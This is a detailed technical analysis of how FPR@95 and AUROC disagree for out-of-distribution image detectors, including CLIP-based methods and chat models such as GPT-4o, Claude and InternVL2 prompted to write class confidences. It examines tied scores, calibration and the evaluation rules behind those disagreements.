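In Chen and colleagues' results, GL-MCM also does better than MCM on FPR@95 but worse on AUROC. Neither detector needs training, and GL-MCM is a variant of MCM that also scores the best-matching patch of the image. With the first 500 ImageNet classes as ID, MCM averaged an FPR@95 of 14.70% and an AUROC of 96.79%, while GL-MCM averaged 13.84% and 96.53%. Most of this disagreement comes from averaging across datasets, as with MOS. Adding the patch score lowered FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 14.85% to 4.30% but raised it on Texture from 20.46% to 27.91%, and AUROC fell by more on Texture than it rose on iNaturalist.

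## GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude asked for their confidence

Unlike CLIP, which gives a similarity for every class name, a chat model gives only text, so its detection score has to come from that text. Kim and colleagues asked three proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write their confidence as numbers. They ran OpenCLIP on the same benchmark for comparison. At 95% TPR, Claude accepted a smaller share of the OoD images than OpenCLIP, but its AUROC was almost ten points lower.

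### The prompt

Each query pairs one image with the same prompt. The prompt lists 200 ImageNet class names and then a 201st option, "none of these classes", which Kim and colleagues call the rejection class. The model has to name one option as its prediction and write a confidence for each of the 201 options, between 0.00 and 100.00.

Kim and colleagues added the rejection class because predictions for OoD images often fell outside the list without it. The prompt allows the model to choose this class if the image fits none of the 200 classes, if the model is unsure whether the image belongs to one of them, or if it would need another class. The condition about being unsure does not match the definition of OoD. A blurred photograph of a listed dog breed is ID, but a model that follows the instruction may well reject it. Such rejections can affect FPR@95 because the ID images with the lowest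 scores set the threshold.

The prompt then gives guidelines: confidences may be decimals, the highest must go to the predicted class, at least one must be above zero, and the model must write all 201 even when it rejects the image. These rules address failures that Kim and colleagues saw in earlier trials. Previous studies had asked only for the confidence in the predicted class, and a list of 201 gives a model many more chances to make mistakes. The prompt ends with two sample answers, one that picks an ID class and one that picks the rejection class, because the model tended to imitate a single sample whatever the image showed. In a test on InternVL2-76B, an open model, the guidelines and samples together removed nearly 90% of the failures.

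The confidences are separate ratings rather than a probability distribution, so they do not have to add up to 100. Kim and colleagues dropped that requirement because the answers improved without it, particularly for OoD images. A sample answer in their simplified version of the prompt gives 73.07 for "car", 54.94 for "cat" and 23.03 for "deer".

Kim and colleagues estimate that InternVL2-76B needs 5,350 tokens (word pieces) of prompt text and 1,936 tokens of answer per image. Running 4,170 images cost them $73 with GPT-4o and $228 with Claude. Because of cost, time and request limits, they used a 25% sample of the benchmark, or 23,031 images.

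### From 201 numbers to one score

The detection score is the largest value of any ID class after a softmax over all 201 numbers:

s(x) = max over ID classes i of exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/τ)

where vᵢ is the number the model wrote for class i and the sum includes the rejection class. If the model leaves out a class, its number counts as 0.

Kim and colleagues do not give the temperature τ or state whether they rescale the numbers before the softmax. If they divided them by 100 and set τ to 1, no score could exceed e/(e + 200), or 1.3%. Their histograms run from 0 to 100, with most scores at the two ends. This suggests that the softmax acts on the raw numbers from 0 to 100 with τ = 1. The calculations below depend on this inference.

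On raw numbers the softmax is extremely steep. If v is the highest ID number and r is the highest number among the other 200 options, the score is approximately

s(x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(r − v))

A lead of 5 points already gives a score of 99.3%. With a lead of 37 points, exp(r − v) is below 10⁻¹⁶, and double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic rounds 1 plus such a small number to 1, so the score is exactly 1. This rounding starts at a lead of 36.7 points for one rival and at most about 42 points for 200 equally strong rivals. In single precision (32-bit), a lead of about 17 points is enough for one rival.

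The answers below come from a version of the prompt that also asked the models for their reasons. Any ID class not listed in a row had a confidence of 0, except in the lorikeet answer, where some unlisted classes had small nonzero values.

| True class | Model | Numbers in the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald eagle (ID) | GPT-4o | bald eagle 98.75, vulture 1.00, none 0.25 | exactly 1 |
| A bird not on the list (OoD) | GPT-4o | lorikeet 94.72, toucan 8.65, none 0.13 | exactly 1 |
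| Centipede (ID) | GPT-4o | none 80.00, snail 45.00, centipede 40.00 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Purple flowers (OoD) | GPT-4o | none 99.99 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Caracal, a wild cat (OoD) | InternVL2-26B | none 99.00 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| Bucket (ID) | InternVL2-26B | none 100.00 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

GPT-4o was slightly more confident about the eagle than about the OoD bird it mistook for a lorikeet. Scoring each image by GPT-4o's highest confidence in any ID class would correctly rank the eagle above the other bird, but after the softmax they tie. GPT-4o's four answers make four pairs of an ID and an OoD image, and the AUROC on these pairs is 75% with the highest ID confidence and 62.5% with the softmax. Four answers are far too few to estimate the effect on the benchmark, but they show how the softmax can lower the AUROC by turning a correct ranking into a tie.

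After the softmax, confident acceptances can tie even when the model's numbers differ by many points, but confident rejections that differ by a single point still get different scores, because double precision can represent numbers far smaller than 10⁻⁴⁴. InternVL2-26B gave every ID class a 0 for both the OoD caracal and the ID bucket, so scoring by the highest ID number would tie the two images. The softmax score is higher for the caracal only because the model gave the rejection class 99.00 for the caracal and 100.00 for the bucket.

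It also lowers the score when two ID classes both receive high confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 to each of two similar retriever breeds and 0 to everything else. The image is very probably ID, but its score is 50%. An OoD image of a bird that gets 30 for "toucan" and 0 for everything else scores almost 100%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the pile-up of scores at 0 and 100 to the models' extreme confidence, with the models giving 100 to one class and 0 to all others. Several of the printed answers do this. But when the top class has one close rival, the score falls between 1% and 99% only if their two numbers are within about 4.6 points of each other. An answer with 60 for "cat" and 40 for the rejection class would also land at 100, so the histograms cannot show how extreme the written numbers were.

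### Results for three proprietary models

The sample contains 2,200 ID images and 20,831 OoD images from five datasets. Each cell below gives FPR@95 first, then AUROC, in percent.

| OoD dataset (images) | OpenCLIP | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (1,304) | 62.27 / 85.31 | 22.30 / 92.08 | 21.55 / 89.03 | 52.92 / 72.18 |
| SSB-Hard (11,770) | 71.48 / 78.36 | 38.95 / 81.41 | 55.24 / 77.40 | 78.41 / 58.09 |
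| iNaturalist (2,500) | 42.76 / 92.49 | 2.06 / 97.58 | 1.53 / 97.73 | 9.23 / 94.93 |
| Textures (1,290) | 47.83 / 89.62 | 7.45 / 95.85 | 5.12 / 95.61 | 10.17 / 94.28 |
| OpenImage-O (3,967) | 47.47 / 90.68 | 3.78 / 97.17 | 5.25 / 96.45 | 18.31 / 89.71 |
| All OoD (20,831) | 61.42 / 83.54 | 23.50 / 88.50 | 32.97 / 85.74 | 49.01 / 73.69 |

(Kim and colleagues list the image counts of Textures and OpenImage-O the other way round, apparently by mistake. OpenCLIP's FPR@95 over all OoD images should equal the average of its five separate values, weighted by the number of images. With the counts as in the table above this gives the published 61.42%, but with the two swapped it gives 61.47%.)

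GPT-4o was better than OpenCLIP by both measures on every dataset. It also classified the ID images slightly more accurately (89.78% against 87.41%). These figures include only answers in the required format, which GPT-4o gave for 85.49% of the images. When Kim and colleagues restricted OpenCLIP to the same images, its results over all OoD data improved only slightly, to an FPR@95 of 58.54% and an AUROC of 84.32%. On a second benchmark, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID, GPT-4o had an FPR@95 of 2.61% and an AUROC of 98.26%, compared with 26.76% and 95.98% for OpenCLIP, but only 66.42% of GPT-4o's answers were usable.

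Gemini had a lower FPR@95 than OpenCLIP on every dataset, but a slightly lower AUROC on SSB-Hard. On NINCO, Gemini had a lower FPR@95 than GPT-4o but also a lower AUROC. The difference in FPR@95 was 0.75 points, or about ten images, which is well within sampling error.

SSB-Hard was the hardest dataset for all four detectors, and it supplies 57% of the OoD images, so it dominates the last row. Some of its labels, such as "American bison", "Bengal tiger" and "attack submarine", are subtypes of the ID classes "bison", "tiger" and "submarine". If a model answers "bison" with high confidence for an American bison, the benchmark counts a false positive even though the answer is correct. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the SSB-Hard errors are of this kind.

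### Claude against OpenCLIP

Over all OoD data, Claude's FPR@95 was 12.4 points better than OpenCLIP's and its AUROC was 9.9 points worse. Sampling error cannot explain the FPR@95 difference. For OpenCLIP, that error is roughly 2 points, and most of it comes from the threshold, which depends on 2,200 ID images.

Claude gave usable answers for only 80.39% of the images, but this does not explain the reversal either. Kim and colleagues also compared the detectors on the 5,707 images for which all the models in that comparison gave usable answers. On these, Claude had a lower FPR@95 than OpenCLIP (51.95% versus 63.06%) and a lower AUROC (71.99% versus 81.69%).

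The reversal does not depend on pooling the datasets, unlike some of the reversals among CLIP detectors, because it appears on NINCO and OpenImage-O separately. Claude was better by both measures on iNaturalist and Textures, and worse by both on SSB-Hard.

The shape of the ROC curves offers an explanation. A two-valued score that accepts 95% of the ID images and 49.01% of the OoD images has an AUROC of

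(1 + 0.95 − 0.4901) / 2 = 73.0%

Claude's AUROC was 73.69%. A single operating point can account for all but 0.7 points of this, even if the scores don't usefully rank the images above the threshold or those below it. The remaining 0.7 points could come from a little ordering within the two groups or from a slightly higher TPR at that point. A two-valued score with the same FPR and a TPR of 96.4% would match Claude's AUROC exactly.

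Kim and colleagues did not publish the distribution of Claude's scores, so the shape of its curve is inferred from two numbers. But the same calculation, applied to each dataset separately, gives results within about 2 points of the published values: 71.0% for NINCO, 58.3% for SSB-Hard, 92.9% for iNaturalist, 92.4% for Textures and 88.3% for OpenImage-O.

OpenCLIP's results fit a different shape. Suppose the ID scores and the OoD scores each follow a normal distribution, with equal spread and with means d standard deviations apart. Then

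AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and FPR@95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. OpenCLIP's AUROC of 83.54% corresponds to d = 1.38, which implies an FPR@95 of 60.5%, less than a point from the published 61.42%. The agreement is looser on some individual datasets. On iNaturalist, for example, the model predicts 35% and OpenCLIP had 42.76%.

The table below applies both calculations to all four detectors.

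| Detector | Published FPR@95 | FPR@95 that normal scores with the same AUROC would have | Published AUROC | AUROC of a two-valued score with the same FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 61.42% | 60.5% | 83.54% | 66.8% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 32.97% | 55.3% | 85.74% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.50% | 47.9% | 88.50% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.01% | 77.3% | 73.69% | 73.0% |

All three chat models have a much lower FPR@95 than normally distributed scores with the same AUROC would give. The AUROCs of GPT-4o and Gemini are about 3 and 5 points above the two-valued estimate, so their scores seem to rank inputs more usefully than Claude's. OpenCLIP's AUROC is almost 17 points above its two-valued estimate.

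The two-valued formula also gives the range in which the measures must disagree. A two-valued score with a TPR of 95% and a false-positive rate F has a higher AUROC than OpenCLIP only if

F < 1.95 − 2 × 0.8354 = 27.9%

Such a detector has a better FPR@95 than OpenCLIP if its F is below 61.42%. If F is also above the lower limit for AUROC, the detector is better by FPR@95 but worse by AUROC. Claude's F of 49.01% falls well within this range. The same comparison can be made for each dataset. Claude is better by both measures on iNaturalist and Textures, where its F is below the AUROC limits of 10.0% and 15.8%. On OpenImage-O and NINCO, its F is above the AUROC limits of 13.6% and 24.4% but below OpenCLIP's FPR@95, so it is better only by FPR@95. On SSB-Hard, Claude's FPR@95 exceeds OpenCLIP's, so it is worse by both measures.

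Claude's results show the same pattern when compared with those of an ordinary image classifier. Kim and colleagues quote published results for ASH, a detector that modifies a trained network's internal activations, applied to a classifier trained with a method called AugMix. On every dataset except SSB-Hard, Claude had the lower FPR@95 and ASH had the higher AUROC. On iNaturalist, Claude had an FPR@95 of 9.23% and an AUROC of 94.93%, while ASH had 19.14% and 95.81%. The classifier's results come from the full benchmark, not the 25% sample, so small differences mean little.

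The choice of detector depends on how many ID images the user is willing to lose. If Claude's scores form one large tie at the top, its ROC curve is a straight line from the origin to its point at 95% TPR, with an FPR of about 46% at 90% TPR and 41% at 80%. Under the normal model, OpenCLIP's FPR is about 46% at 90% TPR and 30% at 80%, so the curves would cross near 90% TPR. A user who can accept losing 20% of the ID images could raise OpenCLIP's threshold and cut its FPR to about half its value at 95% TPR. With Claude's tied scores, no threshold would give 80% TPR, and the user would have to reject some of the accepted images at random to reach that point on the line.

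### The order of the class names

The order in which a prompt lists the 200 class names affects the results. Kim and colleagues tested this on InternVL2-26B with a 5% sample of the benchmark. They had GPT-4o sort the classes into 14 groups, such as birds, insects and musical instruments. One version of the prompt put the group containing the image's true class first, another put it last, and a third reshuffled all the names for every image. Compared with the original prompt, classification accuracy and AUROC rose when the true class's group came first and fell when it came last or the names were shuffled.

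Kim and colleagues infer that the model is biased towards names that appear early in the prompt. They suggest that this may come from its training data, where the text accompanying an image usually mentions the pictured object near the beginning.

Putting the right group first requires knowing the answer, so it is not a usable method. It also gives an advantage only to ID images, because OoD images have no true class on the list. Kim and colleagues therefore used a shuffled list for OoD images in all three versions, so the difference between "right group first" and "random order" must come from the ID images. The random-order result is more relevant to users because it suggests that reordering the same 200 names can change the AUROC. However, the sample had at most 400 ID images, so small differences may be noise.

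The position of the rejection class could also affect the results. It is last in the list, so a preference for early names would lower the confidence it receives and raise the scores of OoD images. Kim and colleagues do not report a test with the rejection class first.

### Newer evaluations

A brief search found no results under this protocol for models released in 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 use similar protocols, but with a different score or task and with older models. Xu and colleagues also tried Qwen2-VL in place of LLaVA-1.5, but neither model computes the detection score in their method.

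*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) evaluates the written confidence of GPT-4o and other multimodal models on question-answering benchmarks. AUROC there measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On three benchmarks, GPT-4o's written confidence had an AUROC of 69.67%, 58.98% and 77.71%, while confidence computed from the probabilities of the tokens in its answers had 91.33%, 74.01% and 90.52%. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, token probabilities also gave the higher AUROC on all three. A model's written confidence can therefore rank its answers much less accurately than its token probabilities do, although judging one's own answers is a different task from detecting OoD images.

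## InternVL2-76B: an FPR@95 of 100% beside an AUROC of 95.6%

FPR@95 and AUROC give conflicting evidence about whether InternVL2-76B, an open model with 76 billion parameters, works as a detector at all. Kim and colleagues gave it the same prompt and the same 25% sample as the proprietary models. With iNaturalist photographs as the OoD images, its FPR@95 was 100.00%, no better than that of a detector that accepts every image. Yet its AUROC was 95.57%, higher than that of both OpenCLIP (92.49%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (94.93%).

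InternVL2-76B's FPR@95 was also 100% on the other four OoD datasets. Two other open models, LLaVA-v1.6 and GLM-4v, had an FPR@95 of 100% on all five. LLaVA-v1.6 classified only 2.45% of the ID images correctly, and its AUROC on iNaturalist was 50.05%, about the level of chance. FPR@95 can therefore be 100% both for a detector that performs near chance and for one that orders more than 95% of the pairs of ID and OoD images correctly.

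### Almost every score is 0 or 100

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause in the distribution of the scores. InternVL2-76B produced almost no scores between 0 and 100, while GPT-4o produced some. They concluded that open models' confidence values need calibration, and repeated this in their conference slides, where they call these models overconfident.

The published iNaturalist results show that some scores tie. Under the limits derived earlier, an FPR@95 of 100% keeps AUROC below 95% unless there are ties, and the published AUROC is 95.57%. The results on the other four datasets don't prove that there are ties, because their AUROCs run from 62.39% to 91.62%, which a score without ties could also produce.

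Now suppose that the score takes exactly two values, with a TPR of t and an FPR of f at its one useful threshold. Solving AUROC = (1 + t − f)/2 for f gives

f = 1 + t − 2 × 0.9557 = t − 0.9114

An FPR@95 of 100% means that t is below 95%, so f must be below 3.9%. Since f cannot be negative, t is at least 91.14%. The model therefore accepts between 91% and 95% of the ID images and fewer than 4% of the iNaturalist photographs. The next lower threshold accepts every image, and the published 100% is the false positive rate at that threshold.

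Another published number narrows the range. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by size. For the ID images, Kim and colleagues report an ECE of 5.52% and an accuracy of 88.30%. Assume that they used the detection score as the confidence. A rejected ID image then has a confidence of 0, and it also counts as misclassified, so it adds nothing to the error. An accepted image has a confidence of 100%, and it adds to the error only if the model chose the wrong listed class. The ECE is therefore t minus the accuracy, which gives

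t = 88.30% + 5.52% = 93.82% and f = 93.82% − 91.14% = 2.68%

The detector flags about 97.3% of the iNaturalist photographs and accepts 93.8% of the ID images. That acceptance rate is 1.18 points below the required 95%, a shortfall of about 26 of the 2,200 ID images.

This operating point, like the other recovered rates below, is calculated from Kim and colleagues' tables; they do not publish it. It depends on the two assumptions just made, both of which can be checked against their results on other samples.

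### Three samples of one benchmark

Kim and colleagues also evaluated the same model on a 5% sample of the benchmark and on the 5,707 images from the 25% sample for which all the compared models gave usable answers. Each cell lists FPR@95 first, then AUROC, in percent.

| OoD dataset | 25% sample | 5% sample | Images all models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 100.00 / 72.27 | 51.28 / 71.89 | 61.69 / 67.38 |
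| SSB-Hard | 100.00 / 62.39 | 71.02 / 62.02 | 83.07 / 56.69 |
| iNaturalist | 100.00 / 95.57 | 2.20 / 96.43 | 2.20 / 97.12 |
| Textures | 100.00 / 91.62 | 10.76 / 92.15 | 9.78 / 93.33 |
| OpenImage-O | 100.00 / 90.12 | 14.27 / 90.40 | 13.92 / 91.26 |
| All OoD | 100.00 / 74.14 | 44.46 / 75.30 | 50.44 / 73.00 |
| Recovered TPR | 93.82 | 95.06 | 96.44 |

On iNaturalist, AUROC varies by about 1.6 points across the three columns, and FPR@95 by almost 98.

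In the last two columns FPR@95 is below 100%, so for a two-valued score it equals f, and the TPR follows directly:

t = 2 × AUROC − 1 + FPR@95

For iNaturalist in the 5% sample, t is 2 × 96.43% − 100% + 2.20% = 95.06%. The other datasets in that column give 95.06% or 95.07%, although their FPRs range from 10.76% to 71.02%. All five datasets share the same ID images, so a two-valued score must give the same t for each. If the score also ranked images usefully within the accepted or the rejected group, it would raise AUROC by a different amount for each dataset, and the calculated t would vary. Claude's results do vary, from 94.6% on SSB-Hard to 99.1% on iNaturalist.

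Adding the calibration error (ECE) to accuracy gives the same TPRs: 89.09% + 5.97% = 95.06% in the 5% sample, and 90.02% + 6.42% = 96.44% on the shared images. This agreement supports using the same sum for the 25% sample, where the FPR@95 of 100% shows only that t is below 95%.

Kim and colleagues report that InternVL2-76B chose the rejection class, "none of these classes", for 2,039 of the 3,671 OoD images with usable answers in the 5% sample, or 55.54%. It chose a listed class for the remaining 44.46%, which equals its FPR@95 over all OoD images. The detection score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model chose a listed class or the rejection class.

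By the same count, the 5% sample came within one ID image of an FPR@95 of 100%. The model gave 4,056 usable answers, 3,671 of them for OOD images and 385 for ID images. A TPR of 95% requires at least 366 of the 385 to score high, and the model reached exactly that minimum, since 366/385 is 95.06%, the recovered value. If it had rejected one more ID image, the TPR would have been 94.81%, FPR@95 would have been 100% on every dataset, and AUROC would have fallen by about 0.13 points.

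With only 385 ID images, the measured TPR can easily fall above or below 95% by chance. If the model's long-run TPR is 93.82%, the value from the larger sample, a random set of 385 has about an 18% chance of containing 366 or more accepted images, enough to reach 95%. The standard-error formula for CLIP detectors does not apply here, because it needs the slope of the ROC curve at the 95% point, where this detector's operating point jumps. Over repeated samples, FPR@95 on iNaturalist would be either a few percent or 100%.

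The images that all models answered show this even more clearly, because they are part of the 25% sample. Restricting the evaluation to them changed none of InternVL2-76B's answers and only removed images for which some other model had failed to give a usable answer. On the remaining images, InternVL2-76B's accuracy was slightly higher (90.02% against 88.30%), its TPR rose above 95%, and its FPR@95 on iNaturalist fell from 100% to 2.20%.

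The method of locating the 95% point can change the result too. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Kim and colleagues reported an FPR@95 of 100% for the 5% sample as well, with the same 4,056 usable answers and the same accuracy as in the final version. AUROC over all OoD images fell from 80.70% to 75.30% between the versions, so the revision changed more than the method of locating that point. The first version's score must have had more than two values, because with 44.46% of the OoD images accepted, a two-valued score would need an impossible TPR of 105.9% to reach an AUROC of 80.70%. The revision also reversed the conclusion about Reflexive Guidance. With it, the model's FPR@95 was 64.36% in both versions, which is better than the 100% without it in the first version but worse than the 44.46% in the final one.

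### The smaller model has the lower FPR@95

InternVL2-26B, a smaller model from the same family, also behaves like a two-valued detector. Its results on the 25% sample imply a TPR of about 99.2% for each of the five datasets, and accuracy plus ECE gives 99.23%. These rates cover only the 62.68% of images for which it gave usable answers.

| OoD dataset | 26B: FPR@95 / AUROC | 76B: FPR@95 / AUROC | 76B: recovered FPR |
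|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 82.59% / 58.32% | 100.00% / 72.27% | 49.3% |
| SSB-Hard | 94.21% / 52.51% | 100.00% / 62.39% | 69.0% |
| iNaturalist | 36.69% / 81.26% | 100.00% / 95.57% | 2.7% |
| Textures | 28.08% / 85.56% | 100.00% / 91.62% | 10.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 50.89% / 74.16% | 100.00% / 90.12% | 13.6% |

On all five datasets, the smaller model has the lower FPR@95 but the larger model has the higher AUROC. In the 5% sample and on the shared images, the larger model is better by both measures on every dataset.

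Neither of the two FPR@95 values in a row is an FPR at 95% TPR. InternVL2-26B rarely chooses the rejection class for an ID image, so its one useful threshold accepts 99.2% of the ID images, and its "FPR@95" is the FPR at that point. The larger model's useful threshold is at 93.8%, just short of the requirement, so its "FPR@95" is the FPR at a TPR of 100%. (Evaluators can locate the 95% point in other ways, which would change both values.)

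Comparing the two useful thresholds is more informative. Out of 100 ID images, the 26B model keeps about five more than the 76B model, but it also wrongly accepts about 34 more out of 100 iNaturalist photographs. A user who needs to keep nearly every ID image might still choose the 26B model, but the published FPR@95 values don't justify that choice.

Kim and colleagues also plotted both measures against model size for the InternVL2 family and concluded that OoD detection improves as the models get larger. Their AUROCs over all OoD images support this, rising from 56.94% for the 4B model to 61.63% for 26B and 74.14% for 76B. The corresponding FPR@95 values are 88.25%, 75.95% and 100%, so the largest model is the worst of the three by that measure. If the 76B model's recovered FPR of 45.5% replaces the 100%, FPR also falls with size, but each value is then measured at a different TPR.

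### The same pattern on CIFAR-10

With the ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID, InternVL2-76B again had an FPR@95 of 100% on every OoD dataset. Its AUROC exceeded 95% on three of the six: 95.99% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 96.64% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 95.65% on Textures. Accuracy plus ECE gives a TPR of 90.93% + 2.36% = 93.29%. The recovered FPR on SVHN is then about 0.01%, which is zero within the rounding of the published figures, so the detector flagged practically every SVHN image as OoD despite its FPR@95 of 100%.

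Kim and colleagues remark that the 26B model did better than the 76B model on this benchmark. Over all OoD images, the gap is about 95 points in FPR@95 (4.77% against 100%) but only 2.4 points in AUROC (96.66% against 94.29%). At their useful thresholds, the two models accept almost the same share of OoD images (4.77% for 26B and 4.71% for 76B), but the 26B model accepts 98.09% of ID images and the 76B model accepts 93.29%. The entire gap in FPR@95 therefore comes from the difference in how many ID images they accept.

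LLaVA-v1.6, which failed on the 200 ImageNet classes, did much better with ten. It classified 83.51% of the ID images correctly, and on MNIST it had an FPR@95 of 100% and an AUROC of 95.75%. These two values also require tied scores, but the scores cannot all be 0 or 100. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, which was 5.58%, so the average ID score was at most 89.09%. If every score were 0 or 100, that average would equal the TPR, and AUROC could not exceed 94.5%. Some scores must therefore fall in between, perhaps those of images LLaVA rejected. The published numbers do not determine its FPR at any particular threshold.

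### Why calibration does not separate ties

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. The usual way to calibrate a finished model is to fit a function g on images with known labels and apply it to the model's scores. But two images with the same score s both receive the new score g(s), so there is still no threshold that can separate them.

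On the 25% sample, InternVL2-76B correctly classifies 94.1% (88.30/93.82) of the ID images it accepts. Changing every score of 100 to 94.1 and leaving every 0 alone would therefore reduce its ECE on these images to zero. The order of the scores would stay the same, so on iNaturalist FPR@95 would still be 100% and AUROC would still be 95.57%.

A model can also have both a low calibration error and an FPR@95 of 100% without any correction. GLM-4v had the lowest ECE of any model on CIFAR-10, at 0.59%, compared with 1.18% for GPT-4o and 2.39% for OpenCLIP. But its FPR@95 was 100% on all six OoD datasets, and its AUROC over all OoD images was 67.79%. Its accuracy plus ECE suggests that it accepted only about 37% of the ID images. Each ID image it rejected had a confidence near 0 and counted as misclassified, so these rejections barely raised its ECE, although rejecting so many ID images is a serious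 failure for a detector.

Rescaling the model's written numbers before the softmax is more promising, because the softmax creates some of the ties. GPT-4o's answers for the bald eagle and the supposed lorikeet tied only after the softmax, and a higher temperature would separate them. But rescaling cannot separate answers that already contain the same numbers. InternVL2-26B gave 99.99 to "tree frog" for an image of a tree frog, which is ID, and 99.99 to "spider web" for an image of a spider, which is OoD. It gave 0 to every other option in both cases, so the two images get the same score at any temperature.

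A separate correction for each class could break this tie. If the answer "spider web" was wrong more often than "tree frog" on labelled images, the correction could lower every "spider web" score. Two images that both received 99.99 for "spider web" would still tie, and separating them would require a finer score from the model itself.

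## One set of scores, several evaluation rules

InternVL2-76B's FPR@95 of 100% is partly a product of the evaluation program. When no two inputs share a score, some threshold accepts almost exactly 95% of the ID inputs, and the method of finding it hardly matters. But if the score takes only two values, there may be no threshold that accepts close to 95%, and programs use different rules to decide what to report instead.

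### Locating the 95% point

Take a two-valued score that accepts 94.0% of the ID inputs and 2.9% of the OoD inputs at its one useful threshold, which is close to the rates recovered for InternVL2-76B on iNaturalist. The next lower threshold accepts everything. A program can do one of three things:

- use the highest threshold with a TPR of at least 95%, as in the definition given earlier, which here accepts every input;
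- use the threshold whose TPR is nearest to 95%, even if it falls short;
- draw a straight line between the two operating points and read off the FPR where the line reaches 95%.

The line rises by 6 points of TPR while the FPR rises by 97.1 points, so the third rule gives

2.9% + (95 − 94)/(100 − 94) × 97.1% = 19.1%

The table shows what each rule reports if the FPR at the useful threshold stays at 2.9% and only the TPR there changes.

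| TPR at the useful threshold | At least 95% | Nearest to 95% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 94% | 100% | 2.9% | 19.1% |
| 89% | 100% | 100% | 55.9% |

Under the nearest-point rule, the reported FPR still jumps, but at a TPR of 90%, where the useful threshold and the accept-everything threshold are equally far from 95%. The rule also reports an FPR for a detector that misses the required TPR, so the FPR means little unless the TPR is reported with it. With linear interpolation, the FPR doesn't jump but rises steeply, by about 16 points for the first point of TPR below 95%.

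A real system could reach the point on the line by accepting all the high-scoring inputs and a random one in six of the low-scoring ones, which would give a TPR of exactly 95% and an FPR of 19.1%. Users probably wouldn't want this filter, because it would let in a sixth of the images with low scores.

Published code contains at least two of these rules. *metric_utils.py*, an evaluation file on GitHub, uses the nearest point. The deciding line is

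`cutoff = np.argmin(np.abs(recall - recall_level))`

where `recall` is the list of TPRs and `recall_level` is 0.95 by default. The function returns the FPR at that position. A comment in the same function notes that scores typically have many tied values, and the code keeps only one operating point per distinct score, so that tied inputs are accepted together. Without that step, a program that went down the sorted list one input at a time could report anything from 2.9% to 100% for the example above, depending on the order in which the tied inputs happened to be listed.

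The documentation of the Python package *OOD Detection Metrics* states the other rule: "Return the FPR when TPR is at least 95%". Its sample data contain five inputs, one of them positive, each with a different score. All three rules give an FPR@95 of 25% on these data, so a user could not tell from the sample which rule a program follows.

Kim and colleagues' tables appear to use the rule that requires a TPR of at least 95%. On the 25% sample, InternVL2-76B's recovered operating point for iNaturalist has a TPR of 93.82% and an FPR of 2.68%. From that point, the nearest-point rule would give an FPR at 95% TPR of 2.7%, and the straight line would give 21.3%. The published value is 100.00%, which fits only the rule that requires at least 95%. This inference assumes a two-valued score, as the recovered rates do.

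The ranking of the two InternVL2 models also depends on the rule. On the 25% sample, the 26B model has the better (lower) published FPR@95 on all five OoD datasets. Under the nearest-point rule, the 76B model would be better on all five. Under the straight-line rule, the 76B model would be better on four and slightly worse on Textures, at 27.7% compared with 26.9% for the 26B model.

The rules usually give similar results for detectors with continuous scores. With 2,200 ID images and no ties, neighbouring operating points differ in TPR by less than 0.05 percentage points. Kim and colleagues took their benchmarks from OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), and copied the results of several ordinary image classifiers from its leaderboard. If the leaderboard's program used another rule, those rows would barely change, while InternVL2-76B's row would change greatly.

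### Credit for a tie

AUROC raises a similar question, because a program has to decide what a tied pair is worth. The usual answer is half a point. A program could also count every tie as a loss for the detector, or as a win. For a two-valued score with TPR t and FPR f, the three choices give

- ties as losses: t(1 − f)
- ties as half: (1 + t − f)/2
- ties as wins: 1 − (1 − t)f

On the 5% sample, where InternVL2-76B's TPR is 95.06%, the results would be as follows.

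| OoD dataset | FPR | Ties as losses | Ties as half | Ties as wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.20% | 93.0% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| NINCO | 51.28% | 46.3% | 71.9% | 97.5% |
| SSB-Hard | 71.02% | 27.5% | 62.0% | 96.5% |

AUROC varies most between evaluation rules for the weakest detectors, because a detector that accepts most OoD images gives the same score to both images in most pairs. In the extreme case, a model that writes the same numbers for every image has an AUROC of 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on how the rule counts ties, and only 50% describes it sensibly.

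Kim and colleagues' AUROC of 71.89% and FPR of 51.28% on NINCO show that they gave ties half credit. Counting ties as losses would imply an impossible TPR of 148% (0.7189/0.4872). Counting them as wins would imply a TPR of 45%, but then the FPR at 95% TPR would be 100%.

The tie rule can also reverse a comparison with a detector that has few ties. On the 25% sample, InternVL2-76B's AUROC on iNaturalist is 95.57%, higher than OpenCLIP's 92.49%. Counting ties as losses would lower InternVL2-76B's AUROC to 91.3%, below OpenCLIP's.

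Papers do not always say how they treat ties. Liang and colleagues describe AUROC as the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one, and do not mention ties. This is harmless for their softmax scores. The treatment of ties is more of a concern in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which measures how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Its formula adds 1 for each pair in which the correct answer has strictly higher confidence than the wrong one, and 0 otherwise, including for ties. The paper gives 0.5 as the value for chance, but this holds for its formula only if there are no ties.

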